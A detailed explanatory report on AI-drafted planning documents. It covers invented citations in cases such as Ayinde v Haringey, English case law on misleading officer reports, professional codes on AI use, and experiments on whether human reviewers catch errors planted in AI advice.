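Opponents of projects have made similar mistakes. Rainforest Reserves Australia, a group that campaigns against renewable energy, described wind farms that do not exist and cited non-existent articles in submissions to a Senate inquiry into misinformation, according to ANU's *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms*. Senators questioned the group at a hearing that dealt largely with its campaign against the Moonlight Range wind farm in Queensland, as RenewEconomy's *Sloppy, misleading and funded by whom?* reports. A search for the articles would have exposed the false citations, and anyone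 who lived near one of the supposed wind farms could have confirmed that it did not exist.

### Invented cases and an invented book

Two cases from outside planning are more fully documented. Frederick Ayinde, a homeless man with serious kidney disease, challenged a decision by the London borough of Haringey that he was not a priority for housing. The legal grounds his barrister drafted cited five court cases that did not exist. The council's side discovered this by trying to read the cases. It wrote to Ayinde's solicitors, who ignored the letter, and then wrote again asking for copies.

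At the hearing, the barrister said she had kept copies of cases in a box and had dragged the citation from a digital list. Mr Justice Ritchie replied that nobody can photocopy a case that doesn't exist. He ordered the barrister and the solicitors to pay some of the council's costs and sent the judgment to their regulators, according to Bristows' *Fake authorities cited by counsel in the High Court*. Two High Court judges returned to the case in June 2025, in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Ritchie did not find that AI had invented the authorities, although Duck describes them as its work. He held that he could not tell whether the barrister had used AI, but that using it without checking the result would have been negligent.

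In the other case, an Australian government department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer systems behind automated penalties in the welfare system. After the report was published, an academic, Chris Rudge, found up to 20 errors. He first noticed a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public law, on a subject outside her field. He knew at once that something was wrong because he had never heard of the book. The report also contained invented quotations attributed to a federal judge. According to Newsday, Deloitte did not disclose that it had used a generative AI system until it issued the corrected version. It refunded part of its fee. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed, much as PwC said of Tromsø.

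Both times, someone who knew the subject and had a reason to read closely found the errors. Haringey's lawyers had to respond to the cited cases, and Rudge knew the professor's work. Planning appeals and legal challenges have informed opponents with a reason to read closely, but a report recommending approval for an uncontentious house extension usually has none.

### Which checks find which errors

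Some of the mistakes in these disputes call for a source check, which means finding the cited document and confirming that it supports the sentence. Others call for local knowledge of the site, the area and what the authority has already decided there.

| Error | Example | Source check | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Research in Tromsø, court cases in *Ayinde* | Exposes it | Seldom helps |
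| Real policy that does not apply | A flood policy cited for a site that does not flood | Confirms the policy, so the error can pass | Exposes it |
| Wrong or missing local detail | Wind farms that do not exist, generic text about schools | Helps only if good local records exist | Exposes it |
| Sheer volume | 500 emails in the Midlands | Takes too long | Helps to pick out the real issues, but somebody still has to read everything |

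For the family's rear extension, a source check would catch an invented policy number, but it would miss an accurate quotation of the tree protection policy that is irrelevant because the only nearby tree blew down last winter. An officer who had visited the site would quickly delete that paragraph.

Source checks also need to be more thorough than many people make them. A reader who only checked that Parsons's links opened a scientific paper would have found nothing wrong. A chatbot's assurance that a source is real also proves little if the chatbot can invent the evidence for it.

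Invented sources dominate the public record partly because they are the easiest errors to prove. A reader can search the law reports to check whether a cited case exists. People can argue over whether a policy is relevant or a description of a street is too bland, so those errors rarely become scandals. Most of the errors reported in detail are in documents from 2025, and current tools that check their citations should invent fewer sources. Errors that only local knowledge exposes may therefore make up a larger share of those that remain, even if the total falls.

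A long AI-generated objection can do harm even if every sentence is true, because reading it takes time an officer would have spent checking something else. The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* warns objectors that overusing AI can stop an inspector from understanding their main points. Smith suggests word limits and firm deadlines for comments. These would help officers, though a strict word limit could also cut the one useful paragraph from a resident who writes badly.

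### Why so few cases come to light

There seems to be no well-documented case of AI inventing a fact or a source in an officer report or planning committee report. Planning officers and consultants now use AI widely enough that it would be surprising if this had never happened.

Authors often don't have to declare their use of AI in planning documents. The Planning Inspectorate asks for a statement in appeals, but no national rule in England covers ordinary applications to councils. Some councils have written their own rules, while others had none. When asked in 2025, Wigan Council said it held no policies or guidance on AI in planning applications. An authority can always ask whether AI was used, and the inspector examining H2 Teesside, a proposed hydrogen plant, wrote to every party to do so. But this relies on people answering honestly and on firms knowing whether their subcontractors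 used AI.

If a document does not declare that AI was used, readers have to infer it from the text. This is especially difficult with planning documents because text pasted from earlier reports already caused similar mistakes. A wrong policy number or a description of the wrong street might come from a language model or from last month's report. The officer who notices the error will probably correct it, leaving no record outside the office.

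Detection software cannot prove that AI wrote a planning document. When iTromsø ran the school documents through a commercial detector, the software flagged nine of the 18 references but found little AI-generated text. The journalists then built their own detector, but it could show only that passages resembled AI writing. The chat logs provided proof, but the municipality refused to release them until the county governor ruled, after months of appeals, that freedom of information law covered them. Few people would do this much work to check documents for a small project such as a loft conversion.

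These case reports can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, or how many invented citations went unnoticed. According to Duck, a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee had recorded more than 66 confirmed or suspected British cases of AI-hallucinated citations in courts and tribunals by June 2026. If AI had been used in 1,000 filings, that would be about 7% of them, but if it had been used in 100,000, it would be less than 0.1%.

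Rest of World reports that at least six of the 67 sources in South Africa's withdrawn draft AI policy were hallucinations (about 9%), as were 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency (about 5%). These figures are a poor guide to how often errors occur in other documents, because both documents attracted attention for containing false sources. To estimate its own error rate, a planning authority would have to check every source and site detail in a random sample of its AI-assisted reports, including ones that nobody has complained about.

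## What law and professional codes require of the planner

If an AI-assisted report is wrong, the officer who signed it, the officer's manager, the planning authority and the software supplier might all have to answer for it. In England, the courts hold the planning authority accountable, and professional bodies discipline officers and managers who are members. The supplier's liability depends mostly on its contract.

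### Officer, manager, authority and supplier

The council is the legal decision-maker, even when one officer decides the case under delegated powers. In England, only the applicant can appeal, but a neighbour who objects to a permission can ask the High Court to review whether the decision was lawful, normally within six weeks. The council is the defendant, and if it loses, the court usually quashes the permission and orders it to pay costs. The council then has to decide the application again, and the applicant loses the permission, often without having done anything wrong.

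The officer who signed the report does not normally pay anything, but risks discipline at work, a complaint to a professional body, and having to explain their reasoning to a court months later.

In *Professional standards and ethical uses of AI*, Hand reminds members of the Royal Town Planning Institute (RTPI) that a manager is professionally responsible for the team's output. This applies even if the manager never uses AI and the team's planners don't belong to the institute.

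The software supplier is the hardest party to hold liable. Duck cites a 2024 report by the Royal Institute of British Architects for the view that software providers carry no legal liability for false outputs, so the practitioner keeps all the risk. This probably overstates the law, since a supplier can accept liability in its contract, but few suppliers have much reason to do so. The housing ministry bought the PlanAssist tool, so a council that lost a case because of a faulty draft would need a contract term giving it its own claim against the supplier.

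The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, uses the term "liability gap" for harm that is hard to attribute to any one person in the chain of development. Duck's planning example is an officer who relies on an error in an AI-drafted viability appraisal, a calculation of what a developer can afford to provide. Existing law doesn't clearly settle who is at fault. The Commission has begun a project on automated decisions by public bodies, which may lead to legislation.

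### When a misleading report makes a permission unlawful

The main English test for an officer report comes from Lindblom's (2017) summary of the law in *Mansell v Tonbridge and Malling Borough Council*. The court asks whether, on a fair reading of the whole report, the officer "materially misled the members on a matter bearing upon their decision", and whether the error was not corrected before they decided. An error is material if the committee would or might have decided differently without it. The case concerned a developer's plan to replace a barn and a bungalow in Kent with four houses. A neighbour argued that the officer had given the committee bad advice about what the owner could build there anyway, but Lindblom rejected the challenge.

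Lindblom gave three examples of how an officer can mislead a committee, and an AI draft could mislead one in the same ways. It could get a significant fact wrong, for example by placing a house outside a conservation area because someone had digitised the boundary badly. It could misstate what a policy means, for example by relying on the national framework that the government replaced in August 2026. It could also leave out something the committee needed to know, such as the neighbours' kitchen window.

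The test concerns what people read in the report, so it should make no difference whether the misleading sentence came from an officer, a template or a language model, and the council cannot defend itself by blaming the software.

Judges also read officer reports with "reasonable benevolence" and excuse minor errors. Estates Gazette's *R (Thurston Parish Council) v Mid Suffolk District Council* describes a 90-page report on up to 210 homes in Suffolk. The High Court quashed the permission, but the Court of Appeal disagreed because it found no material error in the officers' advice. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal repeated that a court will criticise a report only if it is "significantly misleading", according to 11KBW's *Hughes v Kirklees Council*. Under this test, courts would excuse many minor errors in AI drafts.

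It is less certain that AI drafts deserve the same benevolence. In the Suffolk case, the court treated the decision about how much information to include as part of an officer's expert function. If software left out the kitchen window and the officer didn't notice, nobody exercised that function. No English court seems to have ruled on the point, and a council defending a permission would have little reason to raise it.

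Two cases from 2026 show how advice to a planning committee can fall short of what the law requires, though neither is reported to have involved AI. In Hounslow, a planning inspector had already approved 104 flats on a site when the developer applied to build 132 instead. The officers' report told the committee that the approved scheme was deficient in some respects, although the inspector had found that it wasn't. This made the larger scheme look better by comparison, and the judge held that the committee had proceeded on a false premise (Local Government Lawyer's *High Court quashes planning permission for 132-flat scheme over misleading officers’ report*). In Enfield, the committee never learned that the council's own ecologist disagreed with the claim that a football training centre would increase biodiversity by 33% (Solicitors Journal's *Guardians of Whitewebbs Park v Enfield*).

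A language model could make either mistake without anyone intending it. It might base its account of an earlier scheme's faults on the objections and leave out the inspector's response to those objections. It might reduce an ecologist's three pages to "no objection subject to conditions". The officer would have to read the original documents to notice the mistake.

### A rear extension in Hackney

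The closest guide to how a court would treat an AI draft on a house extension is also a case about human error. In August 2025 Hackney council gave permission to extend a house's lower ground floor by another two metres, to six metres beyond the original back wall, and to enlarge the house in other ways. The woman next door had objected that the scheme broke the council's 45-degree rule. The court quashed the permission on 2 July 2026 in *Manby v LB Hackney* (Russen, 2026).

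The 45-degree rule protects neighbours' light and outlook. The officer draws a line at 45 degrees from the centre of the neighbour's nearest ground-floor window that serves a habitable room. The extension should not cross this line on either the plan or the elevation (the drawing of the building from the side or back).

Suppose Hackney's rule applied to the imagined family's extension, and the centre of the neighbours' kitchen window is 1.5 metres from the boundary. The extension is two metres from the boundary on the other side, so its nearest wall is 3.5 metres sideways from the centre of the window. A 45-degree line from that point goes out one metre for every metre it goes sideways, so if the backs of the two houses are level, it meets the wall 3.5 metres out. The extension is four metres deep, so it extends half a metre past the line.

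Applying the rule takes a minute but requires the position of the window. In Hackney, the applicant's drawing showed the rule only for the neighbour on the other side from the objector, whose home was also missing from the photograph of the back of the house. The case officer did not visit, and relied on the plans and satellite images.

In her report, the officer mentioned the objection and copied the council's explanation of the rule word for word. She then concluded that the effect on neighbours was acceptable, without establishing whether the extension complied with the rule. She explained in a witness statement that she had treated the rule as a flexible guide and had not decided whether the extension met it. She could not remember whether she had believed at the time that the extension complied.

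Russen accepted that the rule was only guidance and that officers could give it whatever weight they reasonably chose, but he held that they first had to work out how it applied to the case. When the council's barrister described the rule as one tool in the box, Russen replied that "the tool has to be taken out of the box". He found that the council had ignored a material consideration, reasoned irrationally, failed to inform itself properly and given inadequate reasons.

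An AI draft could easily fail in the same way. A language model could quote the right policy, summarise the objection and confidently state that the effects were acceptable. Every quotation would pass a source check, so the reviewing officer would have to notice that a calculation was missing between two accurate paragraphs. Software could help if its designers made it flag that the rule applied and that nobody had supplied the window's position.

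The case also narrows a defence that councils might otherwise use. Hackney argued that the case officer had written the report for her team leader, an experienced planner who could fill the gaps from local knowledge. Russen refused to assume this. Both had signed the report, so its reasons belonged to both. Another judge had held in 2023 that the broad principles for committee reports also apply to delegated ones, but a team leader who signs the reasons can't easily claim to have been misled by someone else. Officers make nearly all planning decisions in England, so for most AI drafts the question will probably be whether the signatories considered the point themselves.

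Hackney also argued that it would very likely have granted permission anyway. A court must refuse to quash a decision if the outcome is highly likely to have been much the same without the error. But the neighbour had produced a drawing showing a breach of 1.1 metres, and nobody had disputed its accuracy. The officer considered the breach minor, but Russen declined to adopt her view because that would have meant making the planning judgement himself.

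PlanAssist's record of its steps would have helped only a little in Hackney, because it would show that the tool had read the 45-degree rule but not that either officer had thought about it. A two-line note by the officer on each disputed point would be much better evidence.

### Decisions with no officer

The government's goal of near-instant processing for routine cases might eventually mean decisions that no officer looks at. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules in UK data-protection law for significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person concerned, and solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and get a human to intervene.

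These rules probably apply to householder applications, because the form contains a person's name and address and a refusal stops that person from building. They mostly don't apply to a housebuilding company, since data protection law covers living people. Whether they apply to neighbours is harder to predict. The permission changes none of the neighbours' legal rights, and a court might not consider a darker kitchen a serious enough effect. If a neighbour's letter mentions a disabled relative, it also contains health data, and the law limits automated decisions based on such data much more tightly.

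An officer currently reviews every PlanAssist draft, which should keep the trial outside these rules as long as the review is meaningful. Simply clicking to approve a draft might not count. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring firm SCHUFA, the European Union's Court of Justice held that, under the EU version of the rules, producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. British courts don't have to follow that ruling, but a council whose officers approved each recommendation within seconds would have some trouble showing that they were meaningfully involved.

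Local government law is probably the bigger obstacle to removing the officer. The Local Government Act 1972 allows a council to delegate its decisions to a committee, an officer or another council, but does not mention software. Ministers would probably need new legislation to let councils delegate decisions to software. They could also take the simplest cases out of the application system, as permitted development already does.

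### What the professional bodies ask for

The RTPI can discipline its members, but planning officers in England don't have to be members. The RTPI's *Code of Professional Conduct* (2023) requires members to exercise their independent professional judgement "fearlessly and impartially". An employer can't release them from the code, so a council that told its officers to accept the software's recommendations would put any officers who are RTPI members in breach.

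The RTPI has added advice on AI gradually. In March 2025 it published a practice note that left members to decide how, when and whether to use AI tools, and stressed that they should understand the technology. Hand then applied the existing code to AI and promised a separate guidance note on ethical use. On his reading, planners must check that a summary reflects the nuances of consultees' comments and that a quoted case is real, and they must not use AI in place of expertise they lack, for instance in ecology or heritage.

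The RTPI's *Accuracy* (2026), a February guidance note on errors in general, gives more practical detail. Members must take all reasonable steps to ensure the information they rely on is accurate, and must record those steps. In one of its cases, residents disputed a consultant's figures for a farm's livestock, but it was enough that the consultant had stated that the client supplied them. In another, a consultant stated on a form that a new house would connect to the main sewer, but the road had none, as other applications there made clear. The institute found a breach because the consultant could easily have checked.

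An invented policy number looks much more like the sewer than the livestock, because anyone can look it up. Writing "according to the software" would probably not help the planner. The RTPI lets members assume that information is accurate if it comes from a source they know to be reliable, such as another professional. A language model doesn't fit that description very well, although this could change for narrow tasks if an authority measured a tool's error rate and found it low.

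Under the same note, members should present a statement such as "The proposal will not have an adverse effect" as an opinion and explain how they reached it. Members also must not sign opinions they don't hold. An officer who signs an AI draft containing the sentence "the loss of light would be limited" is therefore confirming that this is their own opinion. This is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because most officers could honestly confirm that after reading a plausible draft.

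In the United States, the code of ethics of the American Institute of Certified Planners separates aspirations from enforceable rules. Only a breach of the rules can lead to discipline, which can include loss of certification. The American Planning Association's *Planning Ethics and Generative AI* applies both parts to AI. In one example, a local government planner drafts staff reports with AI and finds that the text cites the wrong code sections, misreads requirements and omits important information. She should review all of it, correct it by hand and check her employer's rules on disclosure before passing it to her director. The document's heading on disclosure calls for planners to disclose their use of AI "whenever practicable", but the text below it requires them to do so.

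According to the law firm HSF Kramer's article *Can artificial intelligence improve planning*, the Planning Institute of Australia's guidance note of February 2025 distinguishes rule-based software from machine learning. Rule-based software leaves a traceable path from input to result, whereas with machine learning it can be hard to tell which factors influenced a particular outcome. An Australian planner could therefore record exactly why rule-based software rejected a fence for being too high, but would have to supply the reasons for a language model's view of neighbourhood character. The note is advice, and any sanctions would come through the institute's general rules on members' conduct.

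In *The Ethical Concerns of Artificial Intelligence in Urban Planning*, Sanchez, Brenman and Ye (2024) also worry about opaque systems. They found only six publications on planning and AI ethics, so it isn't surprising that the codes are still general.

The most demanding rules come from surveying, a related profession. Some members of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) advise on development and planning. The RICS standard on AI, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), took effect on 9 March 2026 and sets requirements for any AI output that has a material impact on the service. A summary that a surveyor relies on when writing a report would normally count.

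For each such output, a named and qualified surveyor must accept responsibility for a written decision on whether it is reliable. The decision must list the assumptions, each concern and the reason for it, whether anything could reduce the concern, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. Firms that produce outputs in bulk can check random samples at regular intervals instead. Firms must also keep a register of the AI systems they use and a register of risks, which they review at least every quarter. Before buying a system, they must ask the supplier in writing about the training data and the extent of the supplier's liability. If the supplier won't answer, the firm records the missing information as a risk.

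This table compares the three sets of duties that members can most directly breach.

| Duty | RTPI | American certified planners | RICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Take all reasonable steps to avoid errors | Review generated text for errors and omissions | Judge the reliability of each output, or of random samples |
| Record | The steps taken, and all matters relevant to the decision | How they used AI, with its sources | A reliability decision, a system register and a risk register |
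| Disclose | Sources and other people's work | Use of AI, at least where practicable | Use of AI, to clients, in writing and in advance |
| Supervise | Managers take reasonable steps to see that work meets the code | A planner validates the output | A named surveyor takes responsibility, and staff train every year |
| Heaviest sanction | Termination of membership | Loss of certification | Expulsion |

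An RTPI member is unlikely to face the heaviest sanction for a careless AI error. The RTPI's *Sanctions guidance* (2026) gives the example of a document that omits part of the truth without deliberate dishonesty, for which the member would receive a warning. The institute would not usually name the member. Knowingly including false information leads to a reprimand. Suspension and termination are for repeated lies and similar conduct. One or two minor errors would not normally breach the code, though errors throughout a document might.

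RICS already enforces its record-keeping rules strictly. In *Decision of the Disciplinary Panel* (2026), a RICS panel reprimanded and fined a member who had not completed and recorded 20 hours of training. A month later, another panel expelled a member over the same requirement. A missing reliability decision would be just as easy to prove, so surveyors have good reason to write these decisions, though they may end up doing so as a formality. Even so, the standard is the best model here for planning authorities, mainly because it gives duties to the firm as well as to the person who signs. The random samples would also supply the error rate that the published PlanAssist results lack.

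### Declarations and costs in appeals

The Planning Inspectorate, which handles appeals in England, asks for a short declaration from anyone who has deliberately used AI to draft or substantially rewrite text, summarise or analyse material, or create or alter images. They should explain what they used it for and what they checked, and take responsibility for the accuracy of the result. Spelling and grammar tools don't need to be declared. If a case involves several experts, each has to make their own declaration.

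Councils that use AI to summarise residents' comments must also send the inspector the originals, because the summary may have left out a material consideration. The neighbours' comment about a disabled relative would then reach the inspector even if the software and the officer had both missed it.

The Inspectorate's sample declaration for a planning agent includes the statement that AI "was not used to formulate professional planning judgements on the merits". A council that used PlanAssist would find it hard to make that statement truthfully, since the tool drafts the reasoning and recommends a decision. The council could say that an officer had reviewed the judgement and agreed with it, but that is a different claim. Inspectors would learn more if councils had to say which statement was true.

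Planning and Environment Decisions Wales (PEDW), which handles Welsh appeals, concentrates instead on sources and accuracy. Under its *How to use AI responsibly when preparing comments, evidence or submissions* (2026), people should link to the original source and never cite the AI tool. They may submit altered images or recordings only if they declare the changes and the changes help the inspector understand the evidence. Inspectors will disregard undeclared alterations. People should also be ready to answer questions about their submission, possibly under cross-examination.

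The two bodies seem to disagree about residents who need help with technical documents. In the English sample, a member of the public declares that AI helped them "summarise and understand the transport assessment". PEDW tells people not to give an AI service any copyrighted material, including copyrighted documents from PEDW's own casework website. A developer's transport assessment is normally copyrighted, so a Welsh resident who did the same might break the guidance. That seems unfortunate, because explaining technical documents is among the most useful things AI can do for residents.

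In both countries, a party can be ordered to pay another's costs if it behaved unreasonably and made the other side waste money. The Inspectorate warns that improper use of AI may count as unreasonable. PEDW goes further and states that knowingly or negligently presenting inaccurate evidence would be unreasonable. The Welsh rule looks easier to enforce because it doesn't depend on how the false statement got there, so it avoids the doubt over authorship that prevented a costs order in the Wiltshire appeal.

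### Whether a signature is enough

Professional bodies and the developers of PlanAssist give much the same answer to worries about AI drafts, which is that a responsible person reviews the result. For the officer's signature to secure accountability, four premises have to hold:

1. By signing, the officer adopts every statement and judgement in the report.
2. The officer was able to find and correct whatever was wrong.
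3. If the officer missed something, somebody else can discover it and demand an explanation.
4. The consequences reach the people who could have prevented the error.

The premise about adoption is well supported. Russen held that the reasons in the Hackney report were those of both people who signed it, and RTPI members must stand by what they sign.

Whether anyone discovers a mistake depends heavily on the case. The Hackney neighbour knew about the 45-degree rule, hired solicitors and produced a drawing. When nobody objects and the council grants permission, usually nobody has a reason to check. Those who do check may not be able to see what the software wrote. Councils must let the public inspect the background papers to a committee report, but the High Court has held that drafts of the report are not background papers, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *High Court gives guidance on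 sharing draft Officer Reports in planning applications*. A resident who wanted to compare the AI draft with the signed version would probably have to make an information request, as the journalists in Tromsø did.

The consequences of an error fall unevenly. The council pays the costs and the applicant loses the permission, while a careless officer might get a warning that doesn't name them. The supplier may lose nothing, even though it could well be the party best placed to prevent an error that recurs in 50 councils, because it can fix the software for all of them at once.

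The premise about ability is the most doubtful. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what happens when that premise is false. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made fatal errors within minutes. They received much of the blame, although they had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions because of automation, and had to take over at the worst moment.

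A planning officer is in a much better position than those pilots because the officer has days or weeks and can open every document, visit the site and reject the draft. It is fair to blame an officer with a normal caseload who signs a report that quotes a rule but never applies it. *Ayinde* showed that barristers are also blamed for unchecked citations.

But managers can take most of that control away without changing the software. Suppose an officer handles 20 householder cases a week, and the council raises this to 40 because the tool has cut assessment time by 58%. The officer can still reject any draft, but no longer has time to check them all properly. If something goes wrong, the file will show that a trained professional had every document available and signed anyway, so the council would have created a moral crumple zone by raising the caseload.

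Defenders of the signature reasonably reply that if responsibility is spread among the officer, the manager, the council and the supplier, each can assume that somebody else checked. This is roughly what happened with the invented sources in Tromsø. A clear duty on one person gives that person a reason to check, to refuse a bad draft and to complain when the caseload is too high. It also gives the neighbour somebody to question. Elish's argument about who deserves the blame doesn't refute this reply, which is about who will take care next time.

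The incentive works only if the officer is able to check more. An officer with no spare time who fears blame will more likely add standard phrases such as "I have carefully considered all representations", which protect the author without informing the neighbour. So the duty on the officer seems right, but it needs a matching duty on the manager. Under Hand's reading of the RTPI code, managers are already responsible for their team's output. An authority could apply this by having the manager sign for the number of cases each officer reviews and the time allowed per case.

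## Experiments on whether human review catches errors

Professional codes and the makers of PlanAssist rely on an officer to read the AI draft and find its mistakes. No published experiment seems to have tested this by giving planning officers AI-drafted reports with known errors. The Academy of Social Sciences' briefing *AI in urban planning* describes research on AI in the planning process as still at an early stage. In *The Urban Professional in the Age of AI*, Deelstra (2026) warns that evidence from neighbouring fields can identify mechanisms but doesn't prove what happens in planning.

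Most of the experiments come from medicine, where researchers can write cases that have a known right answer. A doctor reading a suggested diagnosis is in a similar position to a planning officer reading a suggested recommendation, but the doctor has minutes instead of days and no site to visit. Unlike a diagnosis, a planning balance also usually has no single right answer. The results are therefore better evidence of whether an officer would notice a false statement about a neighbour's kitchen window than of whether the officer would question how much weight a draft gives to the window's loss of light.

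### Where the doubts began

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, describes two kinds of mistake people make when working with automated aids. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an officer signs a draft that wrongly gives the kitchen a second window. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an officer doesn't ask about the kitchen because the draft leaves it out.

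"Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation" (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that training and instructions can't prevent the bias, and attributed much of it to attention. People watch an automated system less closely when other tasks compete for their time, as they tend to for most planning officers.

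In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm and argued that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the required oversight, and their overrides often make decisions worse. Second, because this oversight fails, the policies give a "false sense of security", which helps agencies adopt faulty tools and avoid blame for the harm. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned human review. The public would then have a say. In 2025 he said that oversight also fails because overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*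 (2025).

Policy has not shifted toward his view. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), wrote that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard.

Green wrote before ChatGPT, mostly about tools that produce a score or a prediction. His claim that people can't oversee these systems may be too pessimistic for drafted reports, because an officer can check a draft against its sources sentence by sentence, which isn't possible with a score. His demand for evidence still applies, and the published results of the PlanAssist trial include no evidence on how well officers review drafts.

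### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

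Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. This gap is an average over all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on those.

The trial's summary doesn't include the number of planted errors the doctors spotted, but their first-choice diagnoses allow a rough estimate. Those diagnoses were right 90.5% of the time in the group given unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group whose advice included errors. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group was right on about 62% of the altered ones. The doctors therefore resisted bad advice more often than not, but their review was a weak safeguard because it missed more than a third of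 serious errors.

Half of the altered set was wrong, so an attentive doctor had far more chances to become suspicious than a planning officer would have with a tool that is wrong in one report in 50. On the other hand, no patients were at risk in the trial, and the doctors averaged 12.5 minutes per case.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on 72 AI-trained doctors. The format was the same, with six cases and three planted errors, but the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark score and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight.

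This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Parasuraman and Manzey. Training may not cure automation bias, but a well-placed warning seems to reduce it. Planning offices could copy the idea cheaply by having other models rate each draft. The ratings would work best on errors that show up in the documents. If nothing in the file gives the position of the kitchen window, three models could easily all give a green light to a draft that gets it wrong.

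### Time pressure and the pull of a number

Planning managers who raise caseloads need to know whether hurried reviewers miss more errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI estimate in view. They worked under a time limit for half of the images in each round.

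Overall, the experts did better with the AI. But in about 7% of assessments, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Such switches were no more frequent under the time limit, but they led to larger errors because hurried experts relied more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on it less, while those who felt more confident during the AI-assisted round relied on it more. An officer's confidence in a reviewed draft is therefore poor evidence that the review was careful.

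Researchers often measure the pull of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) ÷ (advice − own first estimate)

Suppose an officer thinks the extension would take 30% of the kitchen's daylight, the draft says 10%, and the officer settles on 20%. The weight given to the draft is (20 − 30) ÷ (10 − 30), or 0.5, where 0 would mean ignoring the draft and 1 would mean adopting its figure. In a related analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the experts' own first estimates. This can be reasonable, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates is usually better than either. It is a mistake when the draft's figure comes from a drawing that doesn't show the window and the officer has just stood in the kitchen.

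The study is small, and because everyone did the unaided round first, practice may explain part of the improvement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with 27 radiologists that found a much larger effect. The researchers first showed the radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions, supposedly from a new AI product, and then gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Starting with ten correct suggestions resembles office use, where people come to trust a tool on easy cases before they face a hard one.

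### Reviewing written drafts

Officer reports are long texts, so doctors' notes are a closer comparison than short answers such as diagnoses and percentages. Human review also looks more effective on these notes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes for patients leaving an emergency department. The auditors found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited that draft removed the false procedures, and the one who left them in was the least experienced.

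One invented splint is a tiny sample. The omissions are also hard to interpret, because doctors writing the same notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time, which suggests the items mattered little.

*For the record*, a review of voice software in healthcare, cites a larger effect. Human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors reviewing such notes were in the room and remember what the patient said, an advantage that many reviewers of AI drafts lack. A planning officer who has visited the site has a similar advantage. The paper also reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

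### Professionals who did not defer

Some studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Many of the others paid members of the public to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and who had good reason to hurry. The survey suggests that weak incentives cause much of the effect. In a real clinic, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between notes by doctors who had an AI-written assessment of the patient and notes by those who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the assessment, but the trial included no planted errors, so it doesn't measure whether they would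 have caught any.

In public administration, reviewers may defer to algorithms only in some cases. Human-AI Coevolution, an online index of research, lists a study in which participants overrode an algorithm when the evidence contradicted it but tended to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair.

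They would have found it hard to do otherwise, because a biased recommendation about one applicant can look reasonable, and the bias appears only in the pattern across hundreds of applicants. A planning tool that slightly undervalued neighbours' access to daylight would be hard to catch for the same reason.

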